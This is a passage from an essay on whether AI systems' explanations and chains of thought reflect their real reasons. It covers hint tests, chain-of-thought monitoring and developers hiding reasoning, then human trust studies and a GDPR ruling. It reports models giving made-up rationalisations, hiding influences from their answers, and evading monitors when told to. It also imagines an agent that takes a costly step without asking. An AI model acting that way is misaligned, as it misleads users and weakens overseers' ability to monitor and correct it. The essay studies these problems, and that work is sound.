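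He illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it replied that it was. They had asked it to confirm a fact, not to explain itself, but they made the same error of treating another output as an independent check on the first.

Sarkar's argument assumes that the model has no access to its earlier states, which was reasonable in 2024. Lindsey's experiments suggest that this isn't strictly true, though the access they found is too inconsistent to support the typical self-explanation. The argument also applies much better to text written after an answer than to a chain of thought, which is part of the process that produces the answer if changing one changes the other, as it did with the televisions.

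In its narrower sense, though, "rationalisation" doesn't imply that the model reflected on anything, and the bank can test whether the term fits such text. If raising the applicant's income doesn't change the recommendation, a letter that gives her income as the reason is a rationalisation. The term doesn't fit every chain of thought that fails a hint test, because some cite reasons that did affect the answer but omit others.

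METR's reply accepts that chains of thought are often unfaithful and denies that this makes them useless. It treats the chain as a scratchpad, not as a report. A model has no need to write down something it can work out in one step, but it has to write something if a task is too complicated to do otherwise. METR therefore repeated the hint test with 131 clues of varying difficulty, attached to maths problems that the models could not solve unaided. It used two standards:

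- Under strict faithfulness, the model has to acknowledge that it used the clue.
- Under relaxed faithfulness, it is enough to write out every major step of working from the clue to the answer.

Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that claims to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. Models often failed the strict standard even with difficult clues. But METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without a chain of thought.

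METR then gave another model the problem and the chain, without the clue, and asked it whether the answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which the answer did, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs in which there was no clue. Both rates are high, but false alarms would add up where cheating is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 48 runs, of which only about 10 would have used one.

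METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them more open about using them. Missing reasoning is also conspicuous when a model answers a very hard maths problem without solving it. In a lending decision, a chain that moves from "her income is modest" to "refuse" has no visible gap, even if the model based its decision entirely on the branch manager's note.

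METR and Sarkar disagree less than they appear to. METR is concerned with an investigator who treats a model's chain of thought as evidence and checks it for anything suspicious, while Sarkar is concerned with a user who believes what she reads. METR also warns against taking these chains at face value, but a refused applicant who gets one in a letter has little choice but to do so.

### Is the model being dishonest?

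The model's statement about carrying the 1 is more safely called inaccurate than a lie, despite the title *Lie to Me*. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and nobody has shown that a model which can't observe how it added two numbers has any belief about how it did so. Even Carson's wider notion of insincerity requires a speaker who could have believed the statement.

The excuse is weaker in the hint test, because the professor's opinion is in the prompt. The model may not know that the opinion changed its answer, but it could have written, without any introspection, that the question came with a suggested answer that might have influenced it. Some models also mention a cue in their reasoning and then leave it out of the visible answer, a mismatch that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines. That looks more like concealment, though it could also come from training models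 to write short answers.

Whether or not "dishonest" fits the model, it can clearly apply to a developer who knows these results and still tells customers they can see how the model thinks. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then offer arguments for and against its answer. This is a sensible default, although "incapable" is now a slight overstatement.

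A developer who has done some testing can say more. If the model wrote a text before answering, the developer may say so. It may also say how often the answer changed when testers altered the text or the factor that the text called decisive, provided it names the tasks and the model version. It should not say that the text is how the model reached its answer. The tests of cues, chains and stated factors can't establish that, and the few studies that look inside a model cover much simpler tasks than judging a loan application.

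A bank that uses such a model can test the account it is about to send. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so it should run each version of the file several times. For the applicant, the result might read:

> The system we use recommended refusing your application and gave your income as the reason. We raised the income in a copy of your file to €50,000, changed nothing else, and ran the system 20 times. It recommended refusal 19 times. We do not know why it did so, and we are not relying on its recommendation. A member of staff will now assess your application without it.

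## What developers let users see of a model's reasoning

To test its language model, the bank needs to know what reason the model gave. Many banks would rent such a model from a large AI company and use it through an API, which lets the bank's software send a file and receive a reply. The AI company decides how much of the chain of thought to send with the reply. It can withhold the full text and give the bank a summary, and the applicant gets whatever the bank passes on.

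### Who can read the chain of thought

In November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returned the raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, a guide for the company's API customers. Customers could ask for a summary, which a different model wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described a similar arrangement in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Google described one for its Gemini models in September 2026.

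| Developer and date | Full chain of thought | Summary | If the customer changes no settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Not available | On request | Newer models return an empty field |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not available | On request, though some customers may have to verify their organisation first | No summary |
| Google, September 2026 | Not available | On request | No summary |

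All three companies charge for the hidden text. Anthropic also sends customers an encrypted copy of it, which their software can send back when a conversation continues. A bank could therefore store the model's complete reasoning about an applicant without being able to read it.

OpenAI was already hiding the text of its models' reasoning when it released its first reasoning models (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Anthropic was more open at first. In October 2025 it still returned the full text from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but told customers who needed it from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team, which would grant access in rare cases.

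In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw chain of thought unless a customer opts out, although OpenAI did not offer this for the models it hosted itself. A bank that ran gpt-oss on its own computers could keep every chain of thought and show it to an auditor.

### What someone who reads only the answer misses

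Open-weight models expose their chain of thought, so researchers can compare it with the answers that follow. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) did this for 12 such models, using the same questions and misleading hints as *Lie to Me*. For the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested, the paper searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

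| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of these cases, compared with about 88% for someone who read both texts.

The models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer in only 19.6% of cases. Models often mentioned in their answers that they were following a professor, but they were more likely to leave out a leaked answer key or an answer they had supposedly given before.

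The 55.4% figure combines two ethically different kinds of omission. In most cases from the least open models, the answer was a single letter, which leaves out the reason but doesn't give a false one. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and then answered "C".

In a worse case, DeepSeek-R1 rationalised its answer to a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. According to its chain of thought, the medical evidence favoured B, but the hint pointed to D. Its answer defended D on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, an argument that appeared nowhere in its chain of thought. A patient reading the answer would have no reason to suspect a rationalisation. The study describes such cases after examining just over 60 examples but doesn't estimate how common they are, so the 55.4%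 shouldn't be read as a rate of made-up reasons.

The word search is also crude. It counts ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source", which a chain of thought of thousands of words is much more likely to contain than a one-letter answer. It can also miss paraphrases. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which could have cut off an acknowledgement. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's still doesn't look like an accident.

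The study can't show how often the same thing happens in models whose developers hide the text. It also didn't test summaries. A summary might have included the answer key, or the program writing the summary might have dropped it as a detail. Suppose a chain of thought mentions an influence in 70 of 100 cases and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. A reader of the summary learns of the influence in 56 cases and can't tell whether the chain or the summary left it out in the other 44.

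### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, as of December 2026, says the company encrypts its models' reasoning mainly to protect the models from distillation. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, here without permission. Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the resulting model can gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards.

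This is a good reason not to give the full text to everyone who opens an account. It also happens to protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration weighs. But a rival would learn almost nothing from two paragraphs about one woman's loan, or from an auditor who reads fifty files on the developer's premises. The difficulty is that a developer can't easily tell a genuine bank from a fake account, so any exception would need some form of vetting. Anthropic's earlier offer to give selected customers the full text suggests that this can work on a small scale. (Whether the law protects such text as a trade secret is a separate matter.)

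Anthropic also points out that a chain of thought can contain private information, which encryption protects if a transcript leaks. This is a strong reason to hide text about other people from the applicant, but a poor reason to hide text about the applicant herself, since the information is hers and she may be the only person who can see that it's wrong.

Another worry is that the text is unfiltered. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for its o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety as the reason for showing only a summary of the reasoning. A model asked about a poison might work through dangerous details before deciding not to share them, and showing the user its chain of thought would reveal them anyway. But a loan file rarely contains such details. Anthropic's API can already redact parts of the reasoning for safety, so developers have an alternative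 to withholding all of it.

### Why a presentable text may be less informative

A subtler argument for secrecy is that a developer will be tempted to tidy up any text that customers can read. Suppose the bank's model sometimes writes, "The branch manager has a bad feeling about her, so refuse." No bank wants an applicant to see that, so the developer could use a program called a grader to give such sentences a low score during training.

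The model can then improve its score either by ignoring the manager's note or by following it without mentioning it, and a grader that reads only the text can't tell which happened. Suppose the note changes the recommendation in 40 of 100 test files, and the chain of thought mentions it in 30 of those. After training, the note still changes 40 recommendations, but the chain of thought mentions it in only 2. The reasoning now looks much fairer, but the developer has lost its evidence of the note's influence in 28 cases.

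The account that helps an overseer may therefore be unfit for the applicant. In December 2025 OpenAI defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. The sentence about the manager's bad feeling is excellent for that purpose, and a chain of thought full of abandoned guesses and half-sentences could be too. But the applicant needs a ground for the refusal that the bank will stand by and that she can check and dispute.

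However, the overseer's version is protected by keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought during training, not by secrecy. A developer could publish every chain without training on any of them, or hide them all from customers and still train on them. OpenAI accidentally did the latter with some recent models, when graders read their chains of thought and the scores affected training. OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. The argument therefore supports a rule about training, with outside review, more than a rule about who may read the chains.

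Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may also have a drawback for users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* hypothesizes that models learn to leave hints and doubts out of their answers because training rewards only the answer. If so, training pushes models to look good in the one text that users normally see. To counter this, a developer would have to reward answers that mention what influenced them, which is hard without a grader that compares the answer with the chain of thought.

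### When the overseer's version gets worse too

Developers' own access to a model's reasoning is valuable only if the text stays informative. OpenAI's statements about this became less optimistic during 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this difficulty as reassuring.

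GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and Gizmodo quoted its safety card as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also had no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. The evasion findings weaken the assurance that a clean chain of thought provides, though evading monitoring when told to does not show that a model does so in ordinary use.

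Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

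A summary can't restore reasoning that the chain of thought no longer contains, but buyers have some choice over how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It called the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax". A bank that assesses ordinary loans probably doesn't need the most capable model and could reasonably accept the extra computation. OpenAI found that asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring the chains of thought it writes in reply can also improve monitoring.

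### Is a labelled summary honest?

A summary can be honest if readers know what it is, so the label has to appear where they read the summary, not just in the developer's documentation. Google's sample code prints "Thought summary" above the text. Anthropic's prints "Thinking", although a different model wrote what follows. If a programmer at the bank copied Anthropic's example, the clerk would think he was reading the model's own words.

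The style of a summary can also mislead. In OpenAI's sample, someone asks for the capital of France, and the summary describes in the first person how "I" might add a hint of the city's charm. The actual answer is one plain sentence that leaves this out. The mismatch is harmless here, but the clerk could easily mistake a first-person summary of a loan assessment for the model's own statement of its real reasons.

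Google also advises customers that they can use the summaries to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". This promises too much, since a summary can leave out even more than the chain of thought did. If the clerk sees a summary, an accurate label would be:

> This is a different system's summary of text that the system wrote before it recommended refusal. We have not seen the original text, and either the summary or the original may leave out something that affected the recommendation.

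This would be honest, but the bank couldn't send it to the applicant as an explanation, because it warns her not to rely on the reasons and gives her no others.

Openly refusing to show the reasoning is honest too. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of November 2026, if a customer asks some of the newer Claude models to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, the API may decline and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". The customer can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of what the model did. Some other refusals come with no category or explanation.

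The three permitted requests differ in usefulness. A short explanation written afterwards has all the weaknesses of any self-explanation. Evidence is more useful because the bank can check the file for the entry the model cites, though finding it doesn't prove that the model relied on it. A summary of actions can be more useful still if someone kept a record to compare it with.

Leaving the reasoning field empty is the hardest of these options to defend. It is reasonable when the reader is a programmer who chose that setting to save time, but a clerk who sees only a recommendation may not realise that the model wrote any reasoning, or that the bank could have asked for a summary.

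If the bank owes the applicant reasons, none of this excuses it from giving them, because it chose a supplier that keeps the model's reasons secret. It has to find its own grounds for the decision or not use the recommendation.

### What a user is owed when an agent has acted

So far the model has only recommended something. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by filling in forms or editing files. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheaper electricity contract and switch her to it. The agent cancels her old contract, which costs her a €90 exit fee, and she wants to know why it did that.

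She is entitled to a list of what the agent did: which sites it visited, which forms it submitted, what it agreed to on her behalf and what she can still undo. The software that carries out these actions can record them as they happen, much as MYCIN recorded the rules it used, so nobody has to trust the model's account. The reasons for hiding a chain of thought apply weakly, if at all, to this list. A rival would gain little from it, and most of the private information in it is her own.

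The agent's reason for accepting the fee is harder to establish. The record may show that it opened the page listing the fee, but not whether the fee affected its choice. If the agent now writes that it judged the savings worth €90, she should see this labelled as the model's own account, though she can check the arithmetic herself.

A message before the cancellation would have helped her more than any explanation afterward, because she could have said no. Some Claude models can write such messages, called progress updates, which Anthropic described in November 2026. In them, the model reports what it just found and what it will do next. They are meant for the person watching, so they avoid some of the conflict between writing for an overseer and writing for a user. But customers receive only a summary of each update, the model can skip any of them, and it writes fewer in long chains of actions,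 where a person is most likely to lose track. A company that offers such an agent should therefore make it stop and ask before it spends money or does something irreversible, rather than rely on the model to mention it.

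## What explanations do to the people who receive them

The woman whose agent accepted a €90 exit fee can check its arithmetic, but she can't check whether the savings were really why it went ahead. Most people who get an explanation from an AI system are in the same position. They see the text but not the process that produced it, so they go by whether it sounds right. Experiments suggest that people don't judge explanations well enough for a provider to leave any of the checking to them, although they aren't as gullible as the most famous of these experiments might imply.

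### An empty reason at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked each of them for permission to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

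| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, it worked no better than giving no reason. The researchers concluded that people respond out of habit when little is at stake, but think about the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

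The groups were small, with 15 or 16 people each in the top row, so the effect of the empty reason was that 14 people agreed instead of 9. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the article, including uncritical ones in applied journals. It also found a partial replication in a paper by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first of Folkes's four studies, with 82 people at copying machines, compliance depended on the kind of reason given, which is hard to explain if people weren't listening to the reasons.

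### An app with nothing to explain

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed her age and weight because the algorithm takes them into account. The last ten were told that the app used these details to calculate her calorie needs, and were shown how certain its recommendations were.

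The app recommended salad for lunch. Four people in each group that received explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than for no explanation.

The answers about understanding are more worrying. Eight of the ten people who had read empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those who had read real explanations and two of those who had read none. None of them could have understood this, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm, and even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place.

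Groups of ten are too small to measure an effect reliably, and choosing lunch for an imaginary parent is a low-stakes task. But Eiband and colleagues usefully recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because a rise in trust might come from the mere presence of an explanation.

### Can people spot an unfaithful explanation?

An unfaithful explanation can be harder for a careful reader to notice than an empty one, because it may contain plenty of detail. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) tested this by altering the explanations that a standard method produced for a program that classifies texts. In an experiment with 200 participants, the altered explanations could fool people. Machine-learning software could detect even seemingly minor alterations, which suggests that someone with the right tools should check explanations.

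Unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the researchers call "bogus". Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, and those who saw the bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. This is evidence against the idea that any fluent text persuades. But people have opinions about pop songs, so participants may have rejected the explanations because they disagreed with them, without noticing that they were unfaithful.

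People can also lose trust in a system because its reasons seem strange. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, studied a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A loan applicant may likewise trust a bank less if it truthfully tells her that her score fell because she filled in the form at three in the morning than if it invents a reason about her income.

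Some people are impressed by explanations they can't follow. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), participants watched videos of three robots fetching food for trapped space explorers across a field of boulders and lava. One robot explained itself only with numbers. Participants without a background in AI took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Those with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them.

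### Arguing for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 589 people gave 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model. Everyone received some feedback that was wrong.

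A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the label accounted for about 70% of the total effect and the explanation for the rest.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not registered this comparison in advance. The difference may arise because honest feedback often confirms what people already think, which leaves less room for change. For example, someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The comparison with a wrong label avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the explanation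 itself persuaded people.

Being reflective or well informed did not seem to protect participants. Their scores on a short test of how well they resist their first, intuitive answer didn't predict who would resist the deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

Explanations with invalid logic misled people less in some cases. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support the verdict than when it did. For true headlines that the AI called false, the logic made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

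Training in logic would be sensible for news readers but would not do much for the loan applicant. In this experiment, a "deceptive" explanation is one that argues for a false verdict, not one that misdescribes how the system reached it. Training can help her recognise a bad reason, but the bank's letter about her income may contain no logical mistake and still not give the real reason for the bank's decision.

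### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely largely on the explanation. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

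The study compared the models' confidence with readers' confidence by measuring how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

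A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, with a median of between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than an answer with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations, where they scored 0.54, than with only the phrase, where they scored 0.57.

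Words about uncertainty were more useful, as people trusted an answer less when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. The researchers therefore simulated a system whose wording matched its actual probabilities, by analysing only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to do better by themselves. Across these experiments, when participants gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

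Neither this study nor the one on headlines showed anyone a chain of thought, which is often much longer than 115 words. If length alone raises people's confidence, a visible chain of thought might raise it a great deal, but these results can't establish that.

### Better decisions or just more agreement

An explanation can also improve people's decisions without informing them. Suppose an AI system that is usually right advises people on yes-or-no questions, and they follow its advice 70% of the time. After the developer adds a fluent explanation, they follow it 85% of the time. Both rates are the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

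| Questions the AI gets right | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 62 | 71 |
| 40 out of 100 | 46 | 43 |

Because explanations made people agree more with both systems, a researcher would report that they help after testing only the better system, or that they do harm after testing only the worse one. A good experiment therefore has to count separately how often people follow good advice and bad advice. People make mistakes with both even without explanations. Schemmer's participants ignored good advice, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters stopped checking the advice they were given.

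*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations from language models can help people check claims, except when the models are convincingly wrong. People who had this help but reached the wrong conclusion still had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people who read an explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved evidence, even when they were wrong, so explanations don't always inflate confidence.

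Danry and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to make people think before they agree with an AI. In one, people choosing healthy food had limited access to the AI's recommendations and had to draw their own conclusions. They relied on the AI less but found the task more demanding. In the other, the system turned its explanation into a question. This helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than explanations from a system that was always correct did.

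These methods give readers some work to do. The radiologists who found more lesions when software highlighted part of an X-ray also had something to check. A bank could likewise list the entries in the applicant's file and ask her whether each one is right.

### The feeling of understanding

In 2021 Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen warned in *Science* that a doctor who reads an explanation of a medical AI's output may feel she understands the system when she doesn't. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, and a second program lists fever and a fast pulse as the main factors. The doctor would have picked the same factors, so she concludes that the system reasons much as she does. She then trusts its prediction for another patient, which actually depends on something else, such as which ward ordered the blood test. If she had known she didn't understand the system, she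 might have treated its output like any other unexplained test result and asked how often it is wrong.

A direct test would have doctors rate their understanding and then predict the system's output for new patients. The worry is justified if explanations raise the ratings but not the accuracy of the predictions. The meal app provides some evidence that explanations raise the ratings, since people felt they understood an algorithm that didn't exist. But they were not doctors, and a doctor who sees hundreds of outputs may learn where a system tends to fail. The experiments above support the mechanism but don't show how strongly it affects clinicians.

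### Accident, intention and the area between

A provider can give people this false sense of understanding by accident or on purpose, and *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) sorts deceptive explanations the same way. Unintentional deception comes from the limits of an explanation method or from human biases, as with the robot whose numbers impressed people. Many philosophers would call this misleading rather than deceptive, since they think deception has to be intended. Intentional deception involves fabrication, concealment or manipulation. A bank would be fabricating if it cited an entry that its model never used, and concealing if it left out the missed payments to avoid a complaint. It might be manipulating the applicant if it picked the comparison group that made her refusal hardest to dispute.

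The most useful part of this taxonomy is its grey area, which Tekkesinoglu defines by degrees of intent and action. It covers providers who know a method's limitations and wilfully ignore or exploit them. Auditors and regulators struggle to tell such a provider from one who chose the same method in good faith.

A bank manager who never checks the letters belongs in the grey area if he knows fluent letters can be wrong. The experiments also make it harder for him to plead ignorance. If he judges the letters by customer satisfaction after learning about the meal app, he is relying on a measure he knows can't detect the problem. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) investigates a further danger, that findings about which explanations people consider most satisfying could be used to generate deceptive ones.

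### When a poor explanation is worse than none

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a poor explanation could do more harm than a prediction with no explanation. They list seven faults: an explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, too revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. Alone or together, these faults can lead to wrong or unfair decisions, manipulation, breaches of privacy, leaked trade secrets, reluctance to use good systems, and wasted effort.

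An explanation can do harm even when it is faithful to the model. In one hypothetical case, a judge reads that the most important factors in a prediction about reoffending were the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. He rejects a plea agreement because of this, although the model had predicted a low risk. He might have decided better if he had seen only the prediction. In another case, a credit officer can't follow a list of 20 SHAP values, so he ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

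A poor explanation is most likely to be worse than silence when it stops someone from looking further. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payments may ask to see the file if the bank gives no reason, but she may not bother if the bank blames her income. An incomplete letter that mentions the missed payments, however, is much better for her than silence. Martens and colleagues argue from experience and examples, and they call for research on how common and serious each fault and harm is. Their work therefore supports caution about poor explanations, but not a general preference for silence.

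Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning her working picture of how something happens. But the letter about income misleads the applicant precisely because it fits her picture so well. They presumably don't think fit is enough, since they list unfaithfulness among the faults, but a provider who adopted only the definition could be satisfied with a plausible falsehood.

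### How a provider could test its explanations

Customers' satisfaction doesn't show that a bank's explanation is true, because they may be equally satisfied with a false one. Asking them is still useful, because an explanation that baffles everyone has also failed, and complaints are good evidence of that.

The bank needs two further tests. One compares the explanation with the model, for example by changing the entry that the letter cites and running the model again. Readers play no part in this. The other checks whether readers can do what they need the explanation for. Suppose the bank gives volunteers 200 invented refusals with their files, plants an error in 100 of the files, and asks which refusals they would dispute. The results for two styles of letter might be:

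| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 90% | 65% |
| Faulty refusals disputed, out of 100 | 15 | 70 |
| Sound refusals disputed, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |

Readers prefer letter A, but letter B is much better at helping them tell faulty refusals from sound ones. The last row matters because people would catch every error if a letter led them to dispute every refusal. The bank should also test an empty letter and no letter, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, to learn how much of the benefit comes from the content.

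A hospital could run a similar test by including some wrong outputs and counting how often doctors overrule them, and how often they overrule correct ones. If it also asked the doctors how well they understood the system, it would learn whether their answers predicted their performance.

### From volunteers to applicants and patients

Participants in the two largest studies were paid volunteers who judged headlines, exam questions or trivia online. A refused applicant has much more at stake, so she may read more carefully, as people at the photocopier seemed to do when the favour was large. She also knows things that no volunteer could, such as whether she has ever missed a payment. But she has no other cases to compare her letter with, and if she expected a refusal, she may accept the first reason she gets. A patient may be frightened or in pain, and often has to rely on a doctor to interpret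 the explanation.

The effect sizes measured with headlines therefore don't carry over to bank letters, so a bank can't assume that a false letter will shift an applicant's beliefs by a third of a point on a five-point scale. The difficulty of recognising an unfaithful explanation carries over much better, because it depends more on what readers can see than on how hard they try. An applicant with a lot at stake could reread the letter about her income many times and still not learn that the bank refused her because she had moved.

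## Who must explain: legal and professional duties

An applicant can't check the bank's letter herself, so she depends on rules that others can enforce. These rules differ on who must explain, who can demand an explanation, what it must cover, and whether it must give the actual reason for the decision. The last difference matters most, because a bank could send a false letter and still comply with a rule that required only clarity and courtesy.

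### A €10 phone contract

The main European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B).

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B had already told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In 2019 an Austrian court held that she could not understand from what D&B had told her how it had arrived at her score. D&B still added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment,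 decided that the firm had done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision, and the court that heard her case found signs that D&B had explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract. The information D&B had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month.

The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that D&B calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check D&B's explanation. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

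### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. D&B would not meet this duty by describing how it usually scores people, or how it could have scored her, if it did something else in her case. The Court required D&B to explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling if the Vienna court confirms that there were two results.

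The judges derived this from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The moral case for self-advocacy is similar, but here the argument supports a claim that CK can take to court.

The Court also held that D&B can't comply through "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The invented one-line loan formula might pass with a sentence of explanation, but the weights of a neural network would not.

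CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and how it used them, however complex the calculation is. A short, vague explanation such as "equal weighting" also fails this test, because it doesn't identify the data or explain how D&B used them to calculate the score.

The Court was more lenient about what might be enough, suggesting that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. This gives companies a practical way to comply, but they choose which counterfactual to give, and it may not reveal a mistake in the file. The loan applicant could find the stranger's missed payments by using a separate right, also in Article 15, to see the data the bank holds about her. Anyone who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for the data as well as the explanation.

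### Trade secrets

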